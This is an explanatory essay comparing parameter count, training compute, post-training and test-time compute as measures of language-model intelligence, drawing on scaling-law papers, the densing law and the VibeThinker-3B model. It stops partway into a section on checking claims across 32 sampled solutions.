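# Raw intelligence, practical capability and parameter count in language models

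## Parameters, training and the other things that make a model capable

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It computes those probabilities using learned numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers usually state a model's size as its parameter count, which in 2026 can be anywhere from a few billion to more than a trillion. Many people treat that count as a measure of the model's intelligence.

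A result from June 2026 fits that reading poorly. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged 94.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, scored 93.3, and GLM-5, with 744 billion, scored 95.8. The examination has 30 problems, so the four scores differ by less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 70.2 and the three large ones scored 82.4, 87.6 and 86.0. *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* points out that the large models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards rather than one shared test set-up, but differences in set-up would be unlikely to explain the gap of 12 to 17 points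 on GPQA-Diamond.

Which of these models is the most intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means and on what parameters do. Parameters are the easier place to start.

### How training sets the parameters

The web primer *Parameters* begins with the school equation y = mx + b, in which m scales the input and b shifts the result. A language model chains together billions of such numbers in many layers, and each number usually takes up 16 bits.

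A model's parameters start out random. During pretraining, the developers run the model over a very large body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a typical large-scale training sequence. The model was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, weighted early towards code and reasoning. A "mid-training" phase on long documents and records of software agents at work then increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000.

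A freshly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training teaches it to follow them by adjusting its parameters, without adding any. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model writes several attempts at one question, a checker grades them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable. In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets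 an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method is most reliable on verifiable tasks, where a program can grade the attempts by checking a final answer or running tests on code.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. For VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues had stronger "teacher" models write several solutions to each problem, discarded the ones that failed checks, and fine-tuned on the rest. Developers also use the technique to combine models of equal size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into one student. The student writes its own answer, and at every token the training pulls its probabilities towards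 those of the relevant teacher. Formally, the training minimises a weighted sum of the divergences D(student ‖ teacher), where D measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This gives the student much more information than one right-or-wrong mark per answer.

Post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its size. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 4.3 on the 2025 AIME. After post-training that cost $7,800, excluding the cost of building the starting model, it scored 74.4. *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* notes that the developers of the 3-billion-parameter successor did not publish a controlled comparison for every stage, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gain.

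### Total parameters, active parameters and compute

A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and sends each token through two. It has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. The guide's rule of thumb is that the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters, while the capacity to store knowledge depends on the total. Memory use also depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts.

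Which of two models is larger can depend on whether size means total or active parameters. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that a dense model with 27 billion parameters beat the company's earlier Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on every major coding benchmark, for instance by 59.3 to 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The newer model has about one-fifteenth as many total parameters but more active ones, 27 billion against 17 billion.

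Total and active parameter counts are sometimes not enough to describe a model's size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a memory module, of which each token uses only a small part. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. DeepSeek says the base version performs comparably to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a third of the total parameters, but that fraction counts only the main network. Including the memory module raises it to 47%. Published counts can also change between releases. DeepSeek gave the preview of V4-Flash as 284 billion parameters, whereas NVIDIA lists the July 2026 release at 304 billion, still with 13 billion active. The later figure probably includes an attached module that speeds up writing by drafting tokens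 in advance.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, also depends on the number of active parameters. It is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition done with each parameter when a token passes through the model, and the other four are used to calculate the corrections.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (operations) |
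|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2,460 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | about 710 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The ratios in the fifth column are far higher than the one recommended in 2022 by research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's error to its size and data. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) followed that recommendation and trained its models on about 20 tokens per active parameter. This ratio is meant to produce the best model for a fixed training budget. Companies go far past it, largely because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. Two models of the same size can therefore differ a hundredfold in how much text they were trained on.

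Developers and users can also use more computation while the model is answering, called test-time compute, and its effects can rival those of training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has one mode that answers directly and others that write out long reasoning first. With the same parameters, it scored 40.8 on problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament in the direct mode, 91.9 with high reasoning effort and 94.8 at the maximum. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, going from the direct mode to the maximum raised the score only from 23.1 to 34.1. Test-time compute can also be used for repeated attempts. VibeThinker-3B's score on the AIME rose from 94.3 to 97.1 when the model produced 32 solutions per problem, checked the main claims in each, and took the answer with the most reliable support.

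### Quantization and the memory rule

Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model keeps the same number of parameters, each with a coarser value. A byte is 8 bits, so the memory that the weights need is easy to estimate:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. A model with 284 billion at 2 bits needs 71 GB, and one with 744 billion at 4 bits needs 372 GB.

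Actual files are larger. The programmer Simon Willison downloaded one of the models above and reported its file sizes (Willison, 2026, in *Qwen3.6-27B*). Unsloth's *GLM-5* guide and the download page *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF* give other file sizes.

| Model and nominal precision | By the rule | Actual file | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | 54 GB | 55.6 GB | Willison |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "4-bit" | 13.5 GB | 16.8 GB | Willison |
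| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, "2-bit" | 71 GB | 86.7 GB | *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF* |
| GLM-5, "2-bit" | 186 GB | 241 GB | Unsloth |
| GLM-5, "1-bit" | 93 GB | 176 GB | Unsloth |

The quantized files are larger than expected mainly because "2-bit" describes only most of the parameters. In the DeepSeek file, the experts that the router chooses among use about 2 bits per parameter, while the attention layers and shared experts use 8 and some small components use 16 or more, for an average of about 2.4. GLM-5's "1-bit" file averages nearly 1.9 bits per parameter.

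Coarser values reduce quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that a dense model at 4 bits usually loses 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and that the 2-bit DeepSeek file loses slightly more. The index combines ten tests, and the best laptop model at the time scored 47. Developers can reduce the loss by simulating the rounding during post-training so that the model adapts to it, as DeepSeek did for V4's experts at 4 bits.

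The rule covers only the weights. A running model also stores intermediate results for every token in its context, and the memory these take varies widely between designs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the main part of this store, or about 0.9 GB for a million tokens, which is roughly a quarter of what V4-Flash needs.

### Small models and local models

A small model has few parameters, while a local model is one that runs on the user's own hardware. A local model can be very large if the machine has enough memory and the model uses few enough bits per parameter. The same 128 GB laptop can run the dense Qwen3.6-27B and the 2-bit DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has ten times as many parameters. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists them at 46 and 47 on the index, but those scores are for the full-precision versions in data centres, not the files on the laptop. *M6 Mac mini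 vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Apple was selling desktops with up to 512 GB of memory by September 2026. That is enough for a 4-bit GLM-5, which takes up 372 GB. *1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a later GLM model running on a 256 GB desktop at about 21.6 tokens a second.

Mixture-of-experts designs are a large part of why this works. To write one token, a computer has to read every active parameter from memory, and on a laptop that reading is the bottleneck. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading about 40 GB per token, so a top laptop of 2024 or 2025 wrote only 8 to 12 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active, and it ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same machine. VibeThinker-3B, for comparison, takes only about 6 GB at 16 bits,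 whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre.

### Four senses of "intelligent"

People who call a language model intelligent mean at least four different things:

- Intelligence is the general ability that grows with a model's size and training and shows itself across many unrelated tasks.
- Intelligence is skill at reasoning, which a model can have without storing many facts.
- Intelligence is efficiency at learning, so that the more intelligent system needs less experience to pick up a skill nobody prepared it for.
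- Intelligence is success at real work, and it belongs to the whole system of model, tools and software.

Raw intelligence is whatever general ability a person believes is in the trained weights, and the four views describe that ability differently. Practical capability is what a model reliably gets done with given tools, software and test-time compute. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Alibaba Cloud reports a score of 59.3 for Qwen3.6-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with a footnote naming the harness and a three-hour time limit, so the score measures the model, the harness and the time limit together. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 40.8 and 94.8 on the same mathematics problems with the same weights, so its practical capability differed between the two runs even though its raw intelligence was the same.

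## The view that intelligence grows with model size and training compute

On this view, developers improve a model at nearly everything at once by making it larger and training it for longer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. Nobody can check this directly, because intelligence has no unit. The quantitative evidence therefore concerns how badly a model predicts text, which developers can measure.

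### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers call this error the loss. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

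loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is a penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is a penalty for limited data. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by only 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by only 18%.

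At the time, developers put most of their extra compute into size. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Although this comparison is part of the classic evidence for scaling, the smaller model did better. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

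The formula also shows how far additional training data can compensate for a smaller model, such as a 7-billion-parameter model meant to match Chinchilla's loss.

| | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | 0.083 | 0.183 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| Loss, including E | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 39.6 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

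The smaller model's size penalty is 0.10 higher, so its data penalty has to fall to 0.064. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.064 gives D ≈ 40 trillion tokens. The smaller model therefore needs 28 times the larger model's data with a tenth of its parameters, so training it takes about 2.8 times the compute.

At about 2.9 billion parameters, the size penalty alone is 0.247, equal to Chinchilla's size and data penalties combined. Below that size, no amount of training data can bring a model's loss down to Chinchilla's.

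Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens means using about 5,700 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Developers already go far past 20 to save on running costs, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that small models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, de Vries's *Go smol or go home* (2023), which uses Chinchilla's formula, estimated that doubling the compute lets developers shrink a model to about 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size, and that going much smaller is close to impossible.

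### What later estimates changed

The coefficients turned out to be wrong in ways that matter for the example. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours out of a graph in the paper's file, and fitted the formula again. They found two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have summed them. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. The new fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Putting each set of coefficients through the same example gives very different answers:

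| Coefficients | Tokens the 7-billion model needs | Compute compared with the 70-billion model | Size below which no data suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 40 trillion | 2.8 times | 2.9 billion |
| Original, unrounded | 106 trillion | 7.6 times | 3.9 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | no amount suffices | – | 10.7 billion |

Under the best of the three fits, a model a tenth of Chinchilla's size can never match it, which is a stronger case for size than the original paper made.

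I would be a mistake to lean on the 10.7 billion, though.

It relies on extrapolating the formula to a range where the formula is inaccurate. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked the formula against hundreds of training runs at Meta and elsewhere, and found errors of several percent where model size and data are most out of balance. These errors are about as large as the effect itself, since the difference in size penalty between the 7-billion and 70-billion models is about 5% of the loss. Their measurements also show that extra data lowers the loss of a large model more than that of a small one. The original formula treats the size and data penalties as independent, so it probably underestimates the loss of a small model trained on a huge amount of data. Their revised formula, (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, cuts the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

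Even with the right formula, the data often don't determine the coefficients precisely. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained on Wikipedia and got 4.26 million for the coefficient A from one choice of training runs and 239 from another. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for fits to four published sets of runs that were at least as good as the standard procedure's. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

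More parameters and more data both lower the loss, with diminishing returns, and that broad pattern is much more certain than any of these numbers. The minimum size is less certain than it looks, because it follows from the form of the equation. Any formula with a size penalty that data cannot remove implies a minimum size, and Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens, came nowhere near it.

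### Loss is not ability

All of this concerns loss on text, which is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 listed subsets of the Pile, a standard text collection. Yet Gopher did better on MMLU's college mathematics questions (37% against 32%) and econometrics questions (43% against 38.6%). These subject tests are short, so some of that difference may be luck. Post-training makes the gap between loss and ability far wider. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 4.3 to 74.4 on the AIME with no added parameters, and the Chinchilla formula would not have predicted that gain.

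People who hold the scaling view mostly accept this and argue that lower loss brings higher ability on average across many tasks. That is an empirical claim about how test scores correlate, and it cannot be derived from the formula.

### Training compute as the unit of intelligence

In a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that training compute is the "local unit of intelligence" for language models. It is local because it is supposed to rank only models that share an architecture and a sensible training recipe. Similarly, dollars measure wealth reasonably well within one country at one time, and Barak thinks brain size roughly ranks species within the genus *Homo*, but neither works as a universal scale.

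Barak then divides training into pretraining and post-training. Pretraining took more than 99.9% of the compute in the models of the time, so he credits it with more than 99.9% of their intelligence. Post-training makes a model useful by directing an ability it already has, as a driver directs a forklift's strength. Barak grants that small, well-tuned models can compete in users' votes with models that have ten times the parameters, but he considers this a difference in usefulness rather than intelligence.

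This argument depends heavily on the condition about sensible recipes. In the Chinchilla example, the two models have the same loss, but the smaller one took 2.8 times the compute, so it would count as more intelligent if we only counted operations. The problem is worse when comparing models from different years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far stronger model from 2026. Barak can answer that the recipe changed, but recipes change so often that the unit may only be useful for comparing models of about the same date.

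The inference from 99.9% of the compute to 99.9% of the intelligence is also doubtful, because it assumes that every operation contributes equally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned above gained nearly all of its AIME score in a round of post-training that used little compute. The scores don't show whether post-training created most of that ability or only brought out what was already in the pretrained weights, as Barak's argument implies.

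### Gwern's case for very large networks

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a more radical suggestion about size in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), though he labels it "unlikely". He starts from some puzzles. Language models need far more text than a person to learn a language. Even a small, old model like GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people can, yet people greatly outperform it at real tasks. The human brain has, very loosely, the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, hundreds of times as many as GPT-3.

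Gwern proposes that people can generalise from so little data because their brains are so large. To imitate this, a developer would train a network of several trillion parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, for relatively few steps, with very large adjustments at each step. The large adjustments would "catapult" the network past solutions that amount to memorisation to ones that generalise well. Such a model would perform poorly until late in training and remember few facts, but would then handle unfamiliar problems much better. Gwern suggests testing the approach on arithmetic and on classifying small images, including images altered to fool a network.

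This proposal is nearly the opposite of what developers do now, and the existing data give it little support. With 10 billion training tokens, the published Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.34 even for an infinitely large model. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, had strangely high losses, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. But all those runs used ordinary training methods, so they don't test the proposal.

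### GPT-4.5

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which let the public try a much larger model. OpenAI did not publish its size. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5* guessed that it had 5 to 7 trillion total parameters, about 600 billion of them active, and used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, but warned that these figures had wide error bars. The price also suggested a larger model, since output cost $150 per million tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o.

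GPT-4.5's extra size brought little improvement on most benchmarks. It had middling scores on coding and technical tests, behind smaller models trained to reason at length. The clear exception was factual recall, where OpenAI reported 62.5% on SimpleQA, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. Admirers said the benchmarks measured the wrong things, and that the model had better taste, humour and understanding of what a user meant. Altman described it as a different kind of intelligence.

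In a quick check, the researcher Andrej Karpathy posted unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts, and most voters preferred GPT-4o, the smaller model, on four of them. Some admirers of GPT-4.5 replied that the voters had poor taste, which may be true but makes the claim that GPT-4.5 is better very hard to test. The comparison was also confounded. According to Interconnects, OpenAI had probably distilled the then-current GPT-4o from GPT-4.5, and GPT-4o's smaller size had probably allowed many more rounds of post-training.

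OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer interface in July 2025 and recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1 instead. No one really refuted the claim that GPT-4.5 had hidden qualities, but no one measured those qualities either. That leaves the gain in factual recall, which people who think size mainly adds knowledge would also have expected.

### Frontier models shrank after GPT-4

If size mattered most, the best models should have kept growing. OpenAI's did for several years, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, by common estimates, 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, that the trend then reversed. He estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

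These size estimates are inferred from speed and price. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, whereas GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second for $30. Erdil modeled the cost of running networks of different sizes on rented chips and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, give or take a factor of two. Models with published sizes support the general picture. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4.

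Erdil's explanations are mostly economic. Demand had surged, so the cost of running models mattered more, and the Chinchilla results had shown that developers could shift compute from parameters to data. Long reasoning and synthetic training data made small, fast models even more attractive. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, for instance, but the training data grew from 2 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. This counts against the idea that parameter count measures intelligence, but much less against Barak's version, because training compute kept rising while model size stayed the same.

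Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave 80% odds that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 fits that forecast if Interconnects' guess at its size is anywhere near right. The sizes of other leading closed models are hard to judge because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish them. Whether open models have grown depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only those used for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many in total, at 1.6 trillion, but activates only 49 billion per token, about an eighth as many as Llama.

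### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University, challenges this view more systematically. It defines capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the tested model's score, divided by the number the tested model has. The paper reported that the highest density among open models was doubling about every 3.3 months. The final version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density would have grown about 170-fold over those 26 months.

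The numerator of the ratio, the effective parameter size, takes several steps to compute. The 2024 version describes them:

1. The researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o, and fitted loss = a/N^α + b/D^β.
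2. Models this small do little better than chance on the benchmarks themselves. To link loss to scores, the researchers therefore used larger models from their own MiniCPM family and fitted an S-shaped curve.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they took its benchmark score and read the curve backwards to get the matching loss.
4. They put that loss into the formula from the first step, set the training data at 1 trillion tokens, and solved for N. This is the effective parameter size.

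MiniCPM-3-4B had a density of about 3, so it scored as well as a reference model with about 12 billion parameters would. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. The researchers calculated density for 29 models using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, then drew a line through the highest densities over time.

There are good reasons to distrust the resulting rate. The researchers never trained the 12-billion-parameter reference model. Their largest was about a fourteenth of that size and saw at most 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the assumed trillion. The densities therefore depend on the kind of extrapolation that Mlodozeniec and Frei found to be so imprecise. Working backwards from benchmark score to loss also magnifies small errors. At 95% of the height of an S-shaped curve, one extra point on a benchmark corresponds to about five times as large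 a change in loss as it does halfway up. A high enough score implies a loss that no reference model could reach with a trillion tokens, so the effective size has no finite value.

Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some models had probably seen test questions or similar material in training, that some developers optimise for benchmarks, and that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Drawing the trend line through the best models makes the inflation worse because it selects the most inflated scores. The researchers also develop the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study. The trend does not hold for rare facts, which small models still recall badly.

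Another problem is that a model can become denser simply by training on more data, because the reference models get 1 trillion tokens however many the tested model had. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla example matches one ten times its size, so on a comparable definition it would have a density of 10 without any improvement in method. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to larger and better training datasets. To that extent, the densing law describes developers using more compute per parameter, which is compatible with Barak's view.

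Small models clearly improved enormously between 2023 and 2025. The doubts are about how quickly they improved and at which tasks.

### Whether small models inherit their ability

Defenders of scale reply that small models are good because large ones came first. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, and Interconnects similarly argued that GPT-4.5's main value may have been in training its successors. VibeThinker-3B learned from solutions written by stronger teachers. Interconnects also cites findings by DeepSeek and others that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models, which would mean that new abilities tend to appear in large models first.

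Distillation does not preserve all of a larger model's ability, however. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models, including the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B had more ability per parameter than the model it came from. The others lost proportionally more ability than parameters, perhaps because their developers had not trained them for long enough.

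Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that, if a 3-billion-parameter model can hold an ability after learning it from a teacher, holding that ability never required hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers may have needed a larger model to discover the ability, but that is a claim about how they make progress, not about how much intelligence fits in a given number of weights. Separating the two claims would require a small model that reached the same scores without learning from any larger one, which is hard to arrange now that language models have written so much of the text on the web.

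## The view that reasoning fits in a small model and only knowledge needs size

A popular explanation for how much a 3-billion-parameter model can do is that the hundreds of billions of additional parameters in a large model mostly store facts. On this view, reasoning needs few parameters, so a developer could make a model far smaller without making it less intelligent, as long as it could look facts up.

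### Karpathy's cognitive core

In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy gave this idea its usual name, the "cognitive core". According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he described a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time on every personal computer. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a very good core might need only about a billion parameters. He was imagining conversations with such a model 20 years after the interview, and said it might not know a fact that a user asked for, but would realise this and look it up.

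He starts from the view that pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up facts, and it develops general procedures, such as working out a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He counts only the procedures as intelligence. The facts take up so many parameters because the training data is poor. A random document from a leading developer's pretraining set is far more likely to be stock tickers or junk than a newspaper article, and a model has to be very big to absorb trillions of tokens of such data. Absorbing them is mostly "memory work instead of cognitive work".

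Karpathy also suspects that all this memory does harm. While he was writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, coding assistants kept suggesting a standard component for coordinating eight chips, although he had deliberately written his own. He blamed their memory of how programmers usually do it. People can't recite a random string of numbers after one reading, and Karpathy considers this an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. Gwern started from much the same contrast between people and language models but concluded that networks should be far larger.

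Patel's calculation helps explain why a model might do better by looking things up than by remembering them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. When the model reads a token in its prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, roughly 35 million times as much. Most of this must be redundant, since identifying one of Llama 3's 128,000 possible tokens takes only 17 bits. Still, a model usually answers questions about a book much better with the relevant chapter in the prompt.

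Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters is a guess. Patel asked why the core shouldn't be far smaller, given that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already beat the original GPT-4. Karpathy replied that a model should need at least a billion "knobs" to do anything interesting, but did not say how he arrived at that number. He also wants the core to keep some knowledge, because a model that has to look up everything can't work through a problem internally.

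In a 2024 remark that Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy explained that such a model can't be trained yet because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A worked chemistry problem, for example, teaches both a method and several facts about chemicals. In his view, models therefore have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need large models to rewrite the data into cleaner examples. Each generation would prepare the data for the next until the training set was close to perfect. Karpathy expected that even GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would be strong by 2024's standards if trained on that set, though its MMLU score might be slightly lower because it would retain less chemistry. His view is therefore consistent with the fact that good small models learn from large ones.

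In a conference talk transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), Altman described a similar ideal, a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". The context would contain every conversation, book and email in the user's life, and the weights would never change. He said that OpenAI couldn't build this yet. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* quotes a later version that adds superhuman reasoning and access to every imaginable tool. Only the weights would be tiny, since a trillion tokens of context would take up 890 terabytes even at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token.

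### How Weibo trained VibeThinker-3B

Karpathy and Altman described models that nobody had built. VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo released in June 2026, is a partial test of the idea. Xu and colleagues wanted to know how good a 3-billion-parameter model could get at problems with checkable answers. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a dense model that Alibaba had pretrained for programming, and only post-trained it.

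The team first created new problems by rewriting mathematics questions that had trustworthy answers and programming questions that had tests. The new problems had no answer key, so stronger teacher models attempted each one several times, and the team treated the majority answer as correct. For problems that required long reasoning, the team kept several different solutions so that the student model would learn more than one approach.

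Weibo's team fine-tuned the model with five passes through the whole collection, then two through a hard subset. The subset contained problems that had solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and that the older VibeThinker-1.5B failed in at least six of eight attempts. For each subject, the team kept the version of the model that found the most valid solutions over repeated attempts, rather than the one with the lowest error, as developers often do. It then merged these versions by combining their parameters. The team wanted reinforcement learning to have a wide range of solutions to select from.

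The reinforcement learning was a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization. It multiplies each attempt's advantage by a weight:

weight = exp(−γD)

D measures how far the share of right attempts is from one half, and γ sets how much that distance reduces the problem's weight. A problem that the model solves four times out of eight counts in full, while one it solves seven times out of eight counts for less. Training covered mathematics, then code, then science, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per solution from the start. VibeThinker-1.5B had benefited from starting with a lower limit and raising it gradually, but the same approach damaged the larger model's long reasoning, and raising the limit later did not fully repair it.

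An extra round of mathematics training rewarded shorter correct solutions. If the only two correct solutions to a problem take 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the shorter one gets a reward of 1.2 and the longer one 0.8, while wrong solutions still get nothing. The team then fine-tuned a single model on correct solutions from the mathematics, code and science stages, favouring those to which the model had assigned low probability. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow instructions about things like format and length.

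VibeThinker-3B is at most a partial example of Karpathy's cognitive core. Larger models wrote much of its training data, as Karpathy said they would have to. But Weibo's team started from a base model with ordinary pretraining and did not try to remove knowledge from it. According to *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, the developers also did not train the model to call tools, so it has no practised way to look up information it lacks.

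### Checking the claims in 32 solutions

Some of the model's best scores depend on a form of test-time compute that Xu and colleagues call Claim-Level Reliability Assessment:

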